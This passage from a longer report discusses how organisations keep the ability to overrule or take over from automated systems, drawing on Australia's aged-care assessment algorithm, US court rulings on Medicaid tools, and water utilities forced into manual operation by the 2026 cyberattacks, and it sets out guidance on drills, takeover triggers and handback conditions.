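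Financial regulation goes further, requiring firms to plan how they would leave a supplier as well as secure the right to do so. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. For technology services that support critical or important functions, these firms must identify alternatives, write an exit plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, also expects plans to cover both an orderly exit and a "stressed exit", in which the supplier has failed.

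Utilities and public agencies could copy this even where no law requires it. The word "sufficiently" is the weak point, because a firm could discuss its plan in a meeting and call that a test. A water company could instead extend the export test described earlier to a full day's pumping, without help from the supplier's engineers.

### One supplier or two

An organisation can also protect itself by dividing the work between two suppliers, but there are good reasons to prefer one. Products from different suppliers have to exchange data, and the connections can fail. Before Phoenix's launch, Canadian departments reported significant mismatches between their human resources systems and the data in Phoenix. A single integrated product has fewer such connections, and its supplier cannot blame anyone else when something breaks. When the attack came, Sainsbury's had just introduced Blue Yonder's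 forecasting and ordering software across its fresh, frozen and long-life food, in a programme its chief executive had called a "game-changer".

Relying on a single supplier also means that one outage can stop all of a company's systems at once. When an outage stopped Morrisons' warehouse software for fresh food, its software for frozen and long-life food kept working, so the company could concentrate on fresh food. If the outage had stopped all three, staff would have had far more stock to count and more systems to replace.

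A second supplier is worth less when the other fallbacks are good. In the earlier example, the water company that paid for upkeep had a 10% chance each year of facing an $800,000 takeover cost. Even a second supplier that removed the whole cost would save only $80,000 a year on average, so the company should rely on its staff and simple rules unless the second contract costs less than that. It might pay somewhat more if competition between the suppliers kept prices down.

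A second supplier can be more worthwhile when software makes too many decisions for people to take over. Digitalisation World's *AI helps with demand planning* describes Blue Yonder's machine-learning program for ordering stock at Morrisons, a different product from the warehouse software that failed. The ordering program made 13 million automatic decisions a day across 491 shops, or about 26,000 for each shop. Staff could not match that by hand, though they could repeat last week's orders for a few days. If that would leave many shelves empty or spoil a lot of food, a second supplier might be worth its price.

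The second supplier has to do real work, because an unused contract gives the customer no trained staff, current data or tested connections. A water company could give it one of five districts, which would also let the company continuously compare the two products. The two suppliers should not share a cloud provider.

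## Keeping the power to overrule in public budgets

A public agency may have trained staff, good records and a working fallback and still be unable to overrule its allocation system, because the law can make the system's result the only one that officials may approve. A water company with the same resources can take over from its software as soon as a manager decides to. The agency has to wait for the law to change before it can correct a budget, even if the assessor, the applicant and the applicant's doctor all agree that the budget is wrong.

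Since 1 November 2025, Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool has determined how much publicly funded help older people get at home under the Support at Home program. A trained assessor still interviews each applicant but can't change the funding level the tool produces.

### How assessors lost the override

The software still has an override function, and the department's *My Aged Care Assessor Portal User Guide 7* (2026) has a section on overriding the tool's recommendation. But according to papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law, assessors may use it only to recommend residential care or short-term help, such as end-of-life care. They may not use it to move someone from level 3 to level 4 of ongoing home support.

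Two provisions create this restriction. Section 78 of the Aged Care Act 2024 requires the assessment delegate, the official who approves the decision, to follow criteria set out in rules. Those criteria are in section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025, which the department reads as ruling out any level except the one the tool produces.

Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that early departmental guidance promised assessors an override. The government decided to remove it in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, according to evidence at a Senate hearing covered in The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. The department's talking points from the eve of the change were for explaining the limits to the organisations that employ assessors. They show that the department planned to monitor how often assessors used the function and to raise any use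 outside the guidance with their employers.

Finding staff to take over would be fairly easy for now, because assessors who could set budgets already interview the applicants. In December 2024 the department awarded A$1.5 billion in five-year contracts for aged care assessments, according to the national auditor's page *Aged care single assessment system*. The assessors' judgement may get worse if they never use it. Most of the burden of taking over so far has come from delay, which applicants bear while politicians argue over the law.

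### From answers to one of eight funding levels

An assessment can take up to three hours for someone with complex needs, and assessors do about 24% of them by telephone. The assessor asks a standard set of questions and, where they are relevant, uses one or more of 11 clinically tested questionnaires on subjects such as mobility, memory and depression. The algorithm then works in three layers:

1. It identifies what the person can and cannot do.
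2. It considers how well the person's present help meets those needs.
3. It adjusts for "compounding factors", which make one person's situation more complex than another's with similar abilities and help.

The result is one of eight levels of ongoing home support. A separate algorithm sets the person's priority, which affects how long they wait for the money. Assessors can write notes in their own words, but neither calculation uses them. The notes help the assessor write a support plan once the algorithm has set the level.

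The rules spell out the first two layers but not the third, which uses regression equations. These are weighted sums, like the simple score described earlier, but with weights estimated from past cases. In October 2025 a department official wrote that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was not a black box. A year later the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, said that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box" (EconoTimes, *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*, 2026). The department had published information about the algorithm on 6 October 2026, but the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether outsiders could use it to reproduce a result.

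The department says the tool isn't AI, and Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* reports that the department describes it as a rules-based algorithm that uses no machine learning. That is consistent with the three layers, since weights estimated once and then fixed do not learn from new cases. The distinction makes no difference to an assessor who wants to correct a result, because the law would bind them equally if the level came from a neural network or a printed table.

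### The department's case for a binding result

The department's main argument is consistency. Greg Pugh, a senior official, told the Senate hearing that under the old system people with similar needs got very different results depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved about 20–25% of home care packages at the highest of the old levels, but as many as 60% in some parts of the country. Pugh also said some people got more than they needed, and pointed to A$4 billion in unspent package money.

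The regional gap is evidence of inconsistency, because needs are unlikely to differ that much between states, but it does not show which assessors were right. The unspent money is weaker evidence, since people may also not spend it because they can't find a provider or are saving for a bad month.

The second argument is that funds are limited. If the government pays for a fixed amount of care, a larger budget for one person leaves less for the next. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026) accepts that the tool's purpose is consistency, but argues that many of the program's features also ration access and limit spending. An agency can defend rationing, but it should ration openly. If the weights in a formula reflect both need and the state of the budget, a person given a low funding level can't tell whether they need little help or the government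 has little money. It would be clearer to measure need first and then, if the money covers only 90% of the total, pay everyone 90% of what they need.

The department also cites its trials. In 2022 it tested the tool with actors playing the applicants, and assessors could override the tool at that stage. A three-month live trial in 2023 collected 22,002 assessments. The department has told the Ombudsman that more than 200,000 further assessments in 2024–25 informed changes to the algorithm.

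These are large numbers, but the consultancy Taylor Fry, which reviewed the 2023 data for the department, mainly judged whether the data could support a system that ran alongside human funding decisions in 2024–25. It did not examine whether the tool could replace the human decision-maker, and it thought it prudent to run any such system for a period without letting it affect funding. For each of three questionnaires, two on incontinence and one on depression, fewer than 3% of participants (fewer than 660 people) gave answers, probably because few people met the criteria.

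Critics have gone further and said that the department never tried out the algorithm. Both sides may be describing the same facts, since the Ombudsman noted that the trials involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Rintoul's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* reports that officials admitted they did not consult anyone on the final algorithm. The 200,000 assessments could have served as a parallel run. If the department compared the algorithm's levels with those human decision-makers chose in the same cases, publishing the differences would answer much of the criticism.

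### Asking for a review

An applicant who disagrees with the result has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider. Liao reports 989 such requests after the tool became mandatory, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. By early June 2026 the department had finalised 606 of them.

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Original decision kept | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Withdrawn | 215 |
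| No legal standing | 102 |
| Not explained in the published figures | 65 |

The department therefore changed the decision in 22% of finalised requests, or in 59% of the 224 requests where it either kept or changed the decision. The figure given at the earlier Senate hearing was 24 changes out of 181, or 13%.

These percentages don't measure the tool's error rate, because people ask for a review when they think something has gone wrong. The number of requests doesn't show the error rate either. Aged Care Insite's *Senate backs call to scrap aged care assessment tool* quotes the aged care minister, Sam Rae, as saying that assessors completed around 250,000 assessments in the first half of 2026. At that pace, about one assessment in 300 led to a request. Most people may have been satisfied, or frail people who had just been through a long interview may not have wanted to start a dispute.

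A review also has limited power if the reviewer must apply the same rules. A reviewer can correct an answer the assessor recorded wrongly, such as one about bathing, and get a different level. But if every answer is right and the formula gives too little weight to the person's illness, section 78 seems to give the reviewer no more power than the assessor to change the level.

### Fourteen months of partial repairs

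The government has since restored parts of what it removed.

| Date | Change | Time since the override ended |
|---|---|---|
| 3 June 2026 | The government announces a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, a fast-moving and fatal illness | 7 months |
| 29 June 2026 | Delegates can send a finished assessment back so that the assessor can amend the answers | Almost 8 months |
| 11 January 2027 (planned) | A department official can agree that the tool doesn't suit a case and allow another method | Just over 14 months |

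The first of these helps people with a single diagnosis. The second, the editing function, is for fixing mistakes and omissions in assessments, which the software used to lock as soon as the assessor finished them. Delegates can now see the level before and after the changes. The health economist Kathy Eagar called the editing function a "potential workaround that creates extra inefficiencies", according to The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*.

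Critics of the editing function have not stressed that it also gives assessors a reason to distort the record. An assessor who thinks the level is too low, but is allowed to change only the answers, may describe the person as a little worse than they are. The applicant then gets the right budget, but the record is false and the department loses the evidence that its formula failed. Anyone who later updates the weights from those records will build the distortion into the next version. If assessors could openly override the level, the answers would stay accurate and the disagreement would be visible.

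Opponents of the government tried to restore a general override by law. Their bill would have let assessors overturn a result if they believed the tool had underestimated someone's needs or priority, required decision notices to explain how officials used the tool, and allowed anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 to seek a backdated reassessment. The Australian Greens' *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026) records that the Senate passed the bill on 2 July 2026, eight months after the override ended. The governing Labor Party, which has a majority in the House of Representatives, moved to shut down debate there, according to Aged Care Insite's *Aged care wait times fall as human override debate intensifies* (2026). The outlet later reported that the House had rejected the bill. The Senate then passed a non-binding motion calling on the government to abolish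 the tool.

The government instead offered a narrower route, which Parliament approved in October. The Weekly Times' *Minister defends algorithm as watchdog finds unfair outcomes* (2026) explains that an assessor may advise that the tool can't properly assess someone with complex conditions. If a department delegate accepts the advice, the person gets what Rae called "an alternate clinically informed approach". This is the first of the changes that could lead to a different level from the one the formula gives for accurate answers.

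By the time it starts, assessors will have completed about 600,000 assessments since losing the override, if the pace of early 2026 continues. Not all of these involve home support, and nobody knows how many gave the wrong result. But each month of delay adds about 42,000 more, so even a small error rate would affect thousands of people.

### What the Ombudsman and the Senate committee found

The Ombudsman's report of 26 October 2026 found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and introduced it without a meaningful risk assessment. It also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme that claimed debts from welfare recipients. One called for plain explanations, a way to seek review and public access to the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. The other called for a body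 to monitor and audit such decisions.

Its most important recommendation was a law letting assessment delegates replace a result with their own decision when it is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The government accepted six of the ten recommendations but not this one. Rae said that a person had carried out every assessment, and that escalation and override were "importantly different".

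The Ombudsman's report is strong evidence that the department had no adequate way to catch the tool's errors. It provides almost no evidence of how many errors there were, because the Ombudsman did not test whether the results were clinically correct. The industry body Ageing Australia gave the government more than 150 examples of incorrect results, but these cannot be used to estimate an error rate because it chose them for being wrong. An independent review of how the tool sets levels and priorities is due to report in the first half of 2027. It could establish the error rate by having clinicians set levels for a random sample of applicants without seeing the tool's results.

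A Senate committee reached a similar view on the override in November. The Senate had ordered its inquiry, *Support at Home Program* (2025), three days after the tool took effect. The committee recommended that clinicians be able to override the algorithms, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). According to Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026), the interim report said flawed scoring delayed care and pushed people into hospitals or residential care too early. Yesil Science adds, reasonably, that an override would not repair the formula. If assessors had to correct the same mistake every week, the department should change the weights.

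### Disability plans in Australia

Australia is also changing how it sets budgets in the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. Healthed considers this the closest parallel to the aged care tool, because the planned changes appear to rely on scoring tools and on weights that nobody outside government has seen.

Early reports said staff would have no discretion to change the plans the new method produced. The agency that runs the scheme has said trained staff will approve the plans. Both statements could be true, as they are in aged care, where a delegate approves every level but can't change any of them. Julia Atkinson, a department official, told the Senate hearing that the assessor's decision is to run the algorithm and to confirm that the answers describe the person accurately.

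The legal basis for the new method is still developing. Butler (2026), in *Legislation to secure the future of the NDIS passed by the Senate*, announced a bill that includes changes to clarify how "support determinations" work and whom they apply to. How much authority staff will have depends on whether the official who approves a plan may replace the amount, and whether a tribunal may do so on appeal.

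### Court rulings in Arkansas and Idaho

In the United States, courts have stopped states from using similar tools. Nurses in Arkansas once used their judgement to set the hours of home care for people on Medicaid, the public health program for people with low incomes. In 2016 the state began using an algorithm that sorted people into groups, each with a set number of hours. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting the people who had sued, because the department had probably failed to give the public proper notice of the new method.

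In May 2018 a judge barred the department from using the algorithm until it had adopted it lawfully. Within days, the department tried to bring it back through an emergency rule, which the judge also blocked. A different assessment method took effect in January 2019, more than seven months after the ban.

Adults with developmental disabilities in Idaho sued over a tool that set their Medicaid budgets. A federal appeals court ruled in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015) that the state could not cut budgets without properly explaining the cuts. The following year, the trial court found the tool so unreliable that it violated the constitutional right to due process. The state agreed to develop a new tool in a settlement about five years after the lawsuit began.

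While a state prepares a new method, it can keep paying people their earlier budgets, but those budgets become less accurate as their needs change. The court rulings do not establish a right to a human decision. The Arkansas ruling was about public notice, so a state that follows the proper procedure can adopt another algorithm.

### Whether discretion makes budgets unequal

The department is right that human judgement produces unequal results, and a fixed formula does stop two people with the same answers from getting different budgets. But it can also treat people unequally by giving them the same budget when one has a serious need that no question covers. Palliative Care Australia, for example, complains that the tool doesn't specifically assess palliative care needs.

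Statisticians combine the two problems in one measure:

average squared error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far off the results are on average, and variance is how much they scatter around that average. Suppose, with invented figures, that a formula always gives people with a fast-moving illness A$8,000 too little, while assessors are right on average but scatter with a standard deviation of A$5,000. In thousands of dollars, the formula's average squared error is 8² = 64 and the assessors' is 5² = 25, so the assessors do better. If the formula is only A$2,000 off for people with common conditions, its average squared error there is 2² = 4, and it does much better than the assessors.

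If the real figures resemble these, it is best to follow the formula in most cases and override it in some. The department's narrow route works well if officials already know which conditions the formula handles badly. The argument for a general override is that officials often don't know this. The tool had been in use for seven months before the government announced the exception for motor neurone disease.

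Even a formula isn't perfectly consistent, because people still supply the answers. Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* argues that each of the 11 questionnaires has its own error rate and that the errors compound when the tool combines them. That overstates the problem a little, since independent errors partly cancel out when a formula adds up scores. But even a small error can change the result for someone near a cut-off. If scores vary by a standard deviation of 3 points from one interview to the next, someone whose true score is 2 points above a cut-off has about a 25% chance of scoring below it.

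The objection that overrides lead to overspending is harder to answer. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* (2026) describes the Senate bill as letting assessors act when the tool had underestimated someone's needs. Overrides that only raise budgets will increase spending, and assessors who meet a frail person face to face have good reason to be generous. If the total is fixed, less is left for people who are still waiting, whom the assessor never meets.

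The government also argued that a broad override would slow access to care. Waiting times have fallen, but this is poor evidence for a binding formula, because the government also released 83,000 additional places in 2025–26. Rae compares a median assessment wait of under a month with a wait of "as long as" ten months under the old system, which is a typical case against a bad one.

The overrides would take little time. If assessors overrode 5% of 500,000 assessments a year and spent an extra half hour on each, that would add 12,500 hours, or a year's work for about seven full-time staff. The bill's right to a backdated reassessment would take far more time. If a tenth of the people assessed in the first eight months had asked for one, at three hours each, the work would have taken about 100,000 hours, or roughly 60 full-time staff for a year. An agency could reduce that work by starting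 with the people whose results were furthest from what the assessor had expected.

### Designing an override that lasts

**The power to overrule should be written into law.** Australian assessors were promised an override only in departmental guidance, and the government withdrew it before the tool took effect. Removing an override written into the Act would have required a public vote in Parliament. The law should specify who may use the override and on what grounds, and the Ombudsman's two grounds are a reasonable start. It should allow changes to the result in either direction and require a written reason, kept with the other records of the decision. Assessors should record the answers truthfully even when they override the result.

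**Reviewers should be able to set the budget directly.** If they can only send a case back to the same formula, they may get the same result. They also should not report to the managers who run the tool. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) describes human oversight, transparency and review as essential.

The agency also has to employ enough officials to review escalated cases. If assessors escalated 2% of 500,000 assessments, officials would receive 10,000 cases a year, or about 40 each working day. At two hours a case, that is full-time work for about 11 people. With only five, more than half of the cases would join a growing queue, and the right to escalate would be of little use to someone with a fast-moving illness. A provisional budget at the level the assessor recommends would protect people while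 they wait.

An agency should set money aside so that its assessors can raise budgets. Suppose it gives 100,000 people an average of A$20,000 a year, or A$2 billion. If assessors raise 5% of budgets by an average of A$6,000, the extra cost is A$30 million, or 1.5% of the total. If they also lower 2% of budgets by an average of A$4,000, the net cost falls to A$22 million. Without a reserve, the A$30 million of increases would use up money equal to 1,500 average budgets.

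The agency should release the reserve quarterly, so that people assessed late in the year have the same chance as those assessed early. If a quarter's money runs out early, a senior official could approve further large increases while the agency investigates whether the formula has a new flaw or assessors have become too generous. The assessors' written reasons should help the agency tell which.

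Counting each assessor's overrides would discourage their use, so it is safer to check for inconsistency by comparing regions or employers. If assessors override 5% of results overall, an organisation with 2,000 cases should have about 100 overrides, usually between 80 and 120 allowing for chance. An organisation with 200 overrides may serve unusual clients or apply a different standard. To find out which, the agency can use the paired budgets suggested earlier, with a second assessor repeating a random sample of the organisation's cases.

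The sample should include cases where nobody used the override, because an assessor who always accepts the formula can also treat people unequally. The sample would also show whether overrides improve decisions, which the agency needs to know before it widens or narrows the power to override.

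## Rehearsing a takeover, and deciding when to carry one out

An organisation can estimate its takeover time, but it can only measure it by taking over. Cyberattacks have forced many utilities to take over without warning. Their experience helps an organisation plan a drill, which lets it measure the same things at a time it chooses and with the software ready to resume.

### Takeovers forced by cyberattacks

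On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, intruders in the computers of Kyivoblenergo, an electricity distributor, started disconnecting substations, beginning an attack that blacked out parts of western Ukraine. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) reports that 30 substations were cut off for three hours. According to CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*, staff had to go to the substations to restore them, and the dispatch centre switched from automatic to manual mode.

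Power came back within hours, but the manual work went on for much longer. In late February 2016, the US government's industrial cybersecurity team reported that the affected distributors were still operating under constraints. A staffing plan that covered only the first night would have left them short of people for two months.

American water utilities provide more recent cases. In September 2024, an attack with a ransom demand disabled the control systems of the water treatment plant in Arkansas City, Kansas, according to Mondaq's *Hackers Attack Water Treatment Plant in Arkansas City Prompting Federal Investigation*. SecurityWeek's *Kansas Water Facility Switches to Manual Operations Following Cyberattack* reports that the plant switched to manual operation and kept supplying water. In Minot, North Dakota, a city of about 47,000, staff ran the plant by hand for 16 hours after a cyberattack,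 according to a report on longform.social.

In July 2026, a much larger wave of attacks targeted over 100 US water systems, according to the federal cybersecurity agency (TechRadar, *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*). The attackers targeted programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that run pumps and valves by fixed rules. These controllers are not AI, and many only report readings. But the staff who lost them had to do much the same work as staff taking over from a pump optimiser, sometimes without knowing how full the tanks were.

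One Monday morning in Braham, Minnesota, an operator found that the water treatment plant's pump had stopped (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*). Staff isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes (ASIS, 2026, *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants*). The town's water tower usually holds enough for two days, so nobody lost service. Stengle and Tucker (2026), in *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant*, credit the tower, which seems right because staff could have taken ten times as long without the town running out of water.

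A cyberattack hit the water authority of Clayton County, Georgia, which serves more than 250,000 people. On 27 July, some of them lost service for a few hours and had to boil their water afterwards, according to *Metro Atlanta water system hit by cyberattack possibly linked to Iran* (Kann and Trubey, 2026). The authority withheld further details because of the investigation, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had too little stored water or took back control too slowly.

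The time spent on manual work varied even more. Antipov (2026) reports in *Американские водоканалы успешно отбили атаку, просто вернувшись к технологиям прошлого века*, a Russian news report, that Woodbine, New Jersey, fixed its system within two days. Childersburg, Alabama, was still running its waterworks by hand two weeks after the attack, with no effect on supply, while specialists improved the system's security. CISA also refers to "sustained manual operations" at the affected utilities.

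The record is weakest on staffing. Plymouth, Minnesota, lost contact with two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations. Its public works director told CCX Media, a local news outlet, that it was "all hands on deck". The City of Plymouth reported that water levels and quality were unaffected. The City of Maple Plain (2026) had staff watching its system around the clock and postponed two council meetings by a week so that staff could focus on the system.

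A company can estimate how much extra staff time manual operation would require. If it needs two extra people at all hours for two weeks, that is 2 × 24 × 14 = 672 hours, or the full working time of more than eight people. The invented water company in earlier examples has only 12 operators, and they already have shifts to cover.

Borrowing staff from a neighbour might not have worked in July, because attackers hit at least 30 Minnesota systems at about the same time. The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) reports that outside contractors had set up several victims' networks in similar ways, which may have let the attackers repeat their success.

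The same notice says that the harm depended partly on whether a utility could switch to manual operation, and that some utilities suffered flooding or lost pressure. This is the most direct official evidence that the ability to take over matters, but it isn't a controlled comparison, because the harm also depended on what each controller did. WaterWorld's *Multiple Minnesota water utilities investigate coordinated cyberattack* (2026) reports that South St. Paul, Plymouth and Maple Plain all kept services going by hand, but this comes from city officials, who had reason to reassure residents. Many of these were small systems, where an employee can drive to a pump and switch it on. Taking over would probably be harder at a plant where software has set every chemical dose for five years.

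### Designing a drill

Regular manual sessions keep operators in practice, while a drill is meant to measure what would happen if staff had to take over without warning. Drills should therefore be unannounced, but held only once or twice a year so that operators don't stop trusting the software.

1. **Choose one function.** The register of delegated decisions is the place to look, and the best candidate is usually the one where an hour of bad service costs most. The organisation writes down the pass marks now, before anyone has seen a result.
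2. **Withdraw the system without telling the shift.** Staff know that a drill will happen some time this season. Only the observers, a senior manager and the people responsible for public safety know the day. The software keeps calculating in the background, but its outputs no longer reach the equipment or the operators' screens.
3. **Run on the fallback through a demanding period.** For a water company this could be from 5 a.m. to 9 p.m. on a summer weekday, which includes both daily peaks in demand and a change of shift. A drill that ends after an hour can't show whether the second shift understood what the first had done.
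4. **Measure the results.** The observers record the takeover time, the service lost, the errors and the staff hours.
5. **Return to automation.** Operators hand control back by the procedure they would use after a real failure, since that can go wrong too.
6. **Correct what failed.** Each fault gets a named person, a deadline and a repeat test.

An observer needs the power to end the drill. The company might set an abort level of 1,000 cubic metres in the tank, enough for two hours of ordinary demand, at which the software resumes control at once. An aborted drill counts as a failure, but the water supply to customers continues.

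The four measurements need exact definitions, or the shift will argue about them afterwards. Takeover time ends when pressure and tank levels have been under control for half an hour. The observers record separately how long the shift took to notice the problem. Service lost is the number of customers affected multiplied by the hours they were affected. Errors include those that staff caught themselves. Staff hours include the hours of everyone called in from other work, because that work still has to be done later.

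The last step is the easiest to neglect. In Alpena Township, Michigan, which has about 9,100 residents, the July attack cut off remote monitoring, and the contractor had to reprogram controllers at several sites. DysruptionHub's *Alpena Township, Michigan, restores water and sewer monitoring after cyberattack* (2026) reports that in August the trustees put off a decision on spending $14,495 to replace 15 old modems with ones that support additional protections. The trustees may have had good reasons to wait a month, but a drill report is even less likely than a real attack to get a repair approved quickly unless someone is responsible for the repair.

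### Reading the results

In this invented example, the water company's drill began at 5 a.m. with 4,500 cubic metres in the tank, no pumps running and customers drawing 500 cubic metres an hour.

| Measure | Pass mark | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before the shift noticed | 1 hour | 25 minutes | Pass |
| Takeover time | 4 hours | 5 hours 20 minutes | Fail |
| Service lost | None | None | Pass |
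| Errors uncorrected after 30 minutes | None | None; staff corrected three sooner | Pass |
| Extra staff hours | 40 | 36 | Pass |

The one failure matters even though no customer noticed it, because that was luck. The tank's minimum level of 2,500 cubic metres gives staff five hours to notice a failure and take over, and in the drill they needed 5 hours 45 minutes. If the software had failed with the tank at its minimum, the town would have run out of water 45 minutes before the staff were ready.

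According to the observers' log, it took 50 minutes to call in a second operator, 2 hours 40 minutes to find out which pumps were available, an hour to write a schedule, and 50 minutes to bring the tank and the pressure under control. The nightly export of repair records had stopped working after a software update three weeks earlier, so someone had to telephone the repair crews one by one.

Fixing the export would therefore help more than training operators. Even if training halved the hour spent on the schedule, the takeover would still last 4 hours 50 minutes. With a working export, the search might take 20 minutes, cutting the takeover to three hours. Until a second drill confirms the shorter time, the company should raise the tank's minimum level to at least 5.75 × 500 = 2,875 cubic metres.

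The drill is cheap. At $50 an hour, the extra staff cost $1,800 and two observers for 16 hours cost $1,600. If scheduling by hand uses an extra $60 of electricity an hour, that adds $960 over the 16 hours. Two drills a year would cost less than $9,000.

One successful drill doesn't prove much, however, because the best shift may have run it on an easy day. Even if four drills in a row succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 50%, at the usual 95% confidence level. No company can run enough live drills to bring that upper limit down to 5%, so it also needs kinds of rehearsal that are easier to run often.

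### Tabletop exercises, simulators and live drills

In a tabletop exercise, the people who would manage a takeover talk through an invented failure. In a simulator, operators do the work on a model of the system.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it usually misses | Risk to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Disputes about who is in charge, missing telephone numbers, gaps in a supplier's contract | Whether anyone can do the work, and how long it takes | None |
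| Simulator | Speed and errors in storms and rare faults, for every shift | Stuck valves, expired passwords, faulty records, staff who can't be reached | None during the exercise, but a poor model can teach bad habits |
| Live drill | The real takeover time, including the search for people and information | Extreme conditions, which are too dangerous to test in this way | Some, limited by the abort level and by software that is ready to resume |

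It makes sense to use them in that order. A tabletop exercise takes a few hours and might have revealed that nobody in the room knew how to get the list of pumps under repair. It would have missed the broken export, because everyone would have said the list was in the nightly file, and only someone who tried to open the file would have found the problem.

Plymouth lost readings from its towers as well as control of its equipment. A company that has passed an ordinary drill could prepare for this by hiding the tank readings from the shift in a later drill, while observers still see them. Staff would then have to send someone to check the tanks.

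Other services need different live drills. A grid operator could take the optimiser off one group of small power units and leave it running the rest. A benefits agency could have its assessors set budgets by hand for everyone who applies on a given day, then compare those budgets with the tool's before sending out any decisions. This might delay applicants by a day but would not otherwise disadvantage them. The agency would learn how many cases its staff can handle, which matters more to it than how quickly they can start.

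### Triggers

If a shift has to decide during an emergency whether things are bad enough to take over, it will often wait too long. The organisation should write down in advance what will prompt a takeover and how large it should be. These triggers would suit a waterworks.

| Trigger | Example | First response |
|---|---|---|
| A limit is close | The tank is falling towards its minimum and no pump has started | Fixed rules start a pump |
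| The inputs are unreliable | The laboratory and the river sensor disagree by more than 10% | The software only gives advice on dosing |
| The software behaves oddly | A pump starts and stops four times in an hour | An operator takes over that pump |
| Someone may have tampered with it | A controller's password has changed and nobody ordered it | Staff disconnect the system and take over completely |
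| Performance gets slowly worse | Electricity costs more for a month than the fixed rules would have cost | Managers review the software in office hours |
| An operator is worried | A plan could do serious harm and nobody can explain it | The operator takes over the decision and reports it |

The last of these matters because nobody can list every failure beforehand.

A trigger that is too sensitive causes needless takeovers, and one that is too cautious lets real faults continue. The balance depends on what a takeover costs. If p is the probability that the software really is faulty, L the harm that a takeover would prevent and C the cost of the takeover, then taking over is worthwhile when

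pL > C, or p > C / L.

Suppose a serious fault occurs on 0.2% of days. An alarm detects 90% of such faults but also goes off on 1% of the days when nothing is wrong. When it sounds, the probability of a real fault is

(0.002 × 0.9) / (0.002 × 0.9 + 0.998 × 0.01) = 15%.

Its alarms are useful even though most are false. If taking over one pump station costs $5,000 and would prevent $200,000 of harm, it is worth doing whenever the probability of a fault exceeds 2.5%. A full takeover that costs $800,000 and would prevent $4 million of harm requires a probability of 20%, so the company should first take over the one station and look for more evidence. The company without upkeep, whose full takeover costs $4 million, would have to be certain of the fault before acting, and by then the harm might be done.

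Starting with a partial takeover is usually right for this reason, as long as the fault stays in one place and there is time to expand the takeover. It is wrong after a suspected intrusion, because an attacker may also control the parts that still seem to work. Plymouth's staff disconnected everything and went to full manual operation, although they could see trouble in only some of their equipment.

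### Who may order a takeover

The duty operator should be able to order any takeover needed for safety without asking anyone. The outage in Plymouth began overnight on a Sunday, when senior managers are likely to be asleep. Time an operator spends finding one leaves less time to act.

The duty operator's takeover order might last for 12 hours. A named manager then becomes responsible for the decision and has to confirm the order or begin the return to automation. The manager needs a deputy. The supplier should have no veto, since its staff may be slow to accept that their product has failed.

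Operators also have to believe that nobody will blame them for a false alarm. With the alarm described above, about 85% of their takeovers would be unnecessary even if they followed the instructions perfectly. If a manager demanded an explanation for each one, operators would soon start waiting until they were certain before taking over.

### Conditions for handing back

The pressure to return to automation starts at once, because the staff are tired and the fallback costs more. It helps to agree the conditions in advance:

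- Engineers know the cause of the failure, or have isolated the part that contains it.
- They have compared the software and its settings with a copy known to be good.
- Staff have entered everything that changed during the takeover, including promises made by telephone.
- The software has produced plans for a full day without controlling anything, and the operators found those plans acceptable.
- The person who will be on duty when it resumes agrees.

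Comparing controllers' programs with a good copy is essential after an attack. At least one victim in July found that its programs differed from site to site when they should have matched, and the FBI and EPA advise utilities to check a backup for malicious changes before restoring it. Braham was able to recover in 90 minutes because it had a backup, but restoring one made after the intruders arrived could have given them control again.

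Sometimes engineers never find the cause. The company must then either stay on the fallback indefinitely or let the software resume within narrower operating limits, with an operator approving anything outside them. The second option is often reasonable for pumping but rarely for chemical dosing.

Control should return to the AI system in stages and at a quiet time of day, starting with one district. If the same trigger goes off again within a week, the takeover should resume automatically, without another debate.

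Childersburg's two weeks on manual show the advantage of a cheap fallback. The water kept flowing, so the town could finish its security work before reconnecting anything. For the invented water company, scheduling pumps by hand for two weeks would cost a modest $20,000 or so in extra electricity (336 hours at $60), and would give staff time to check the system before trusting it.

### Does an easy takeover invite bad interference?

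If people can take over easily, they may do so when they shouldn't. An operator may distrust a plan just because it looks unfamiliar, or a manager may want to favour one district. Each needless change makes the service a little worse, so a company that bought software to avoid human mistakes might reasonably want to make interference difficult.

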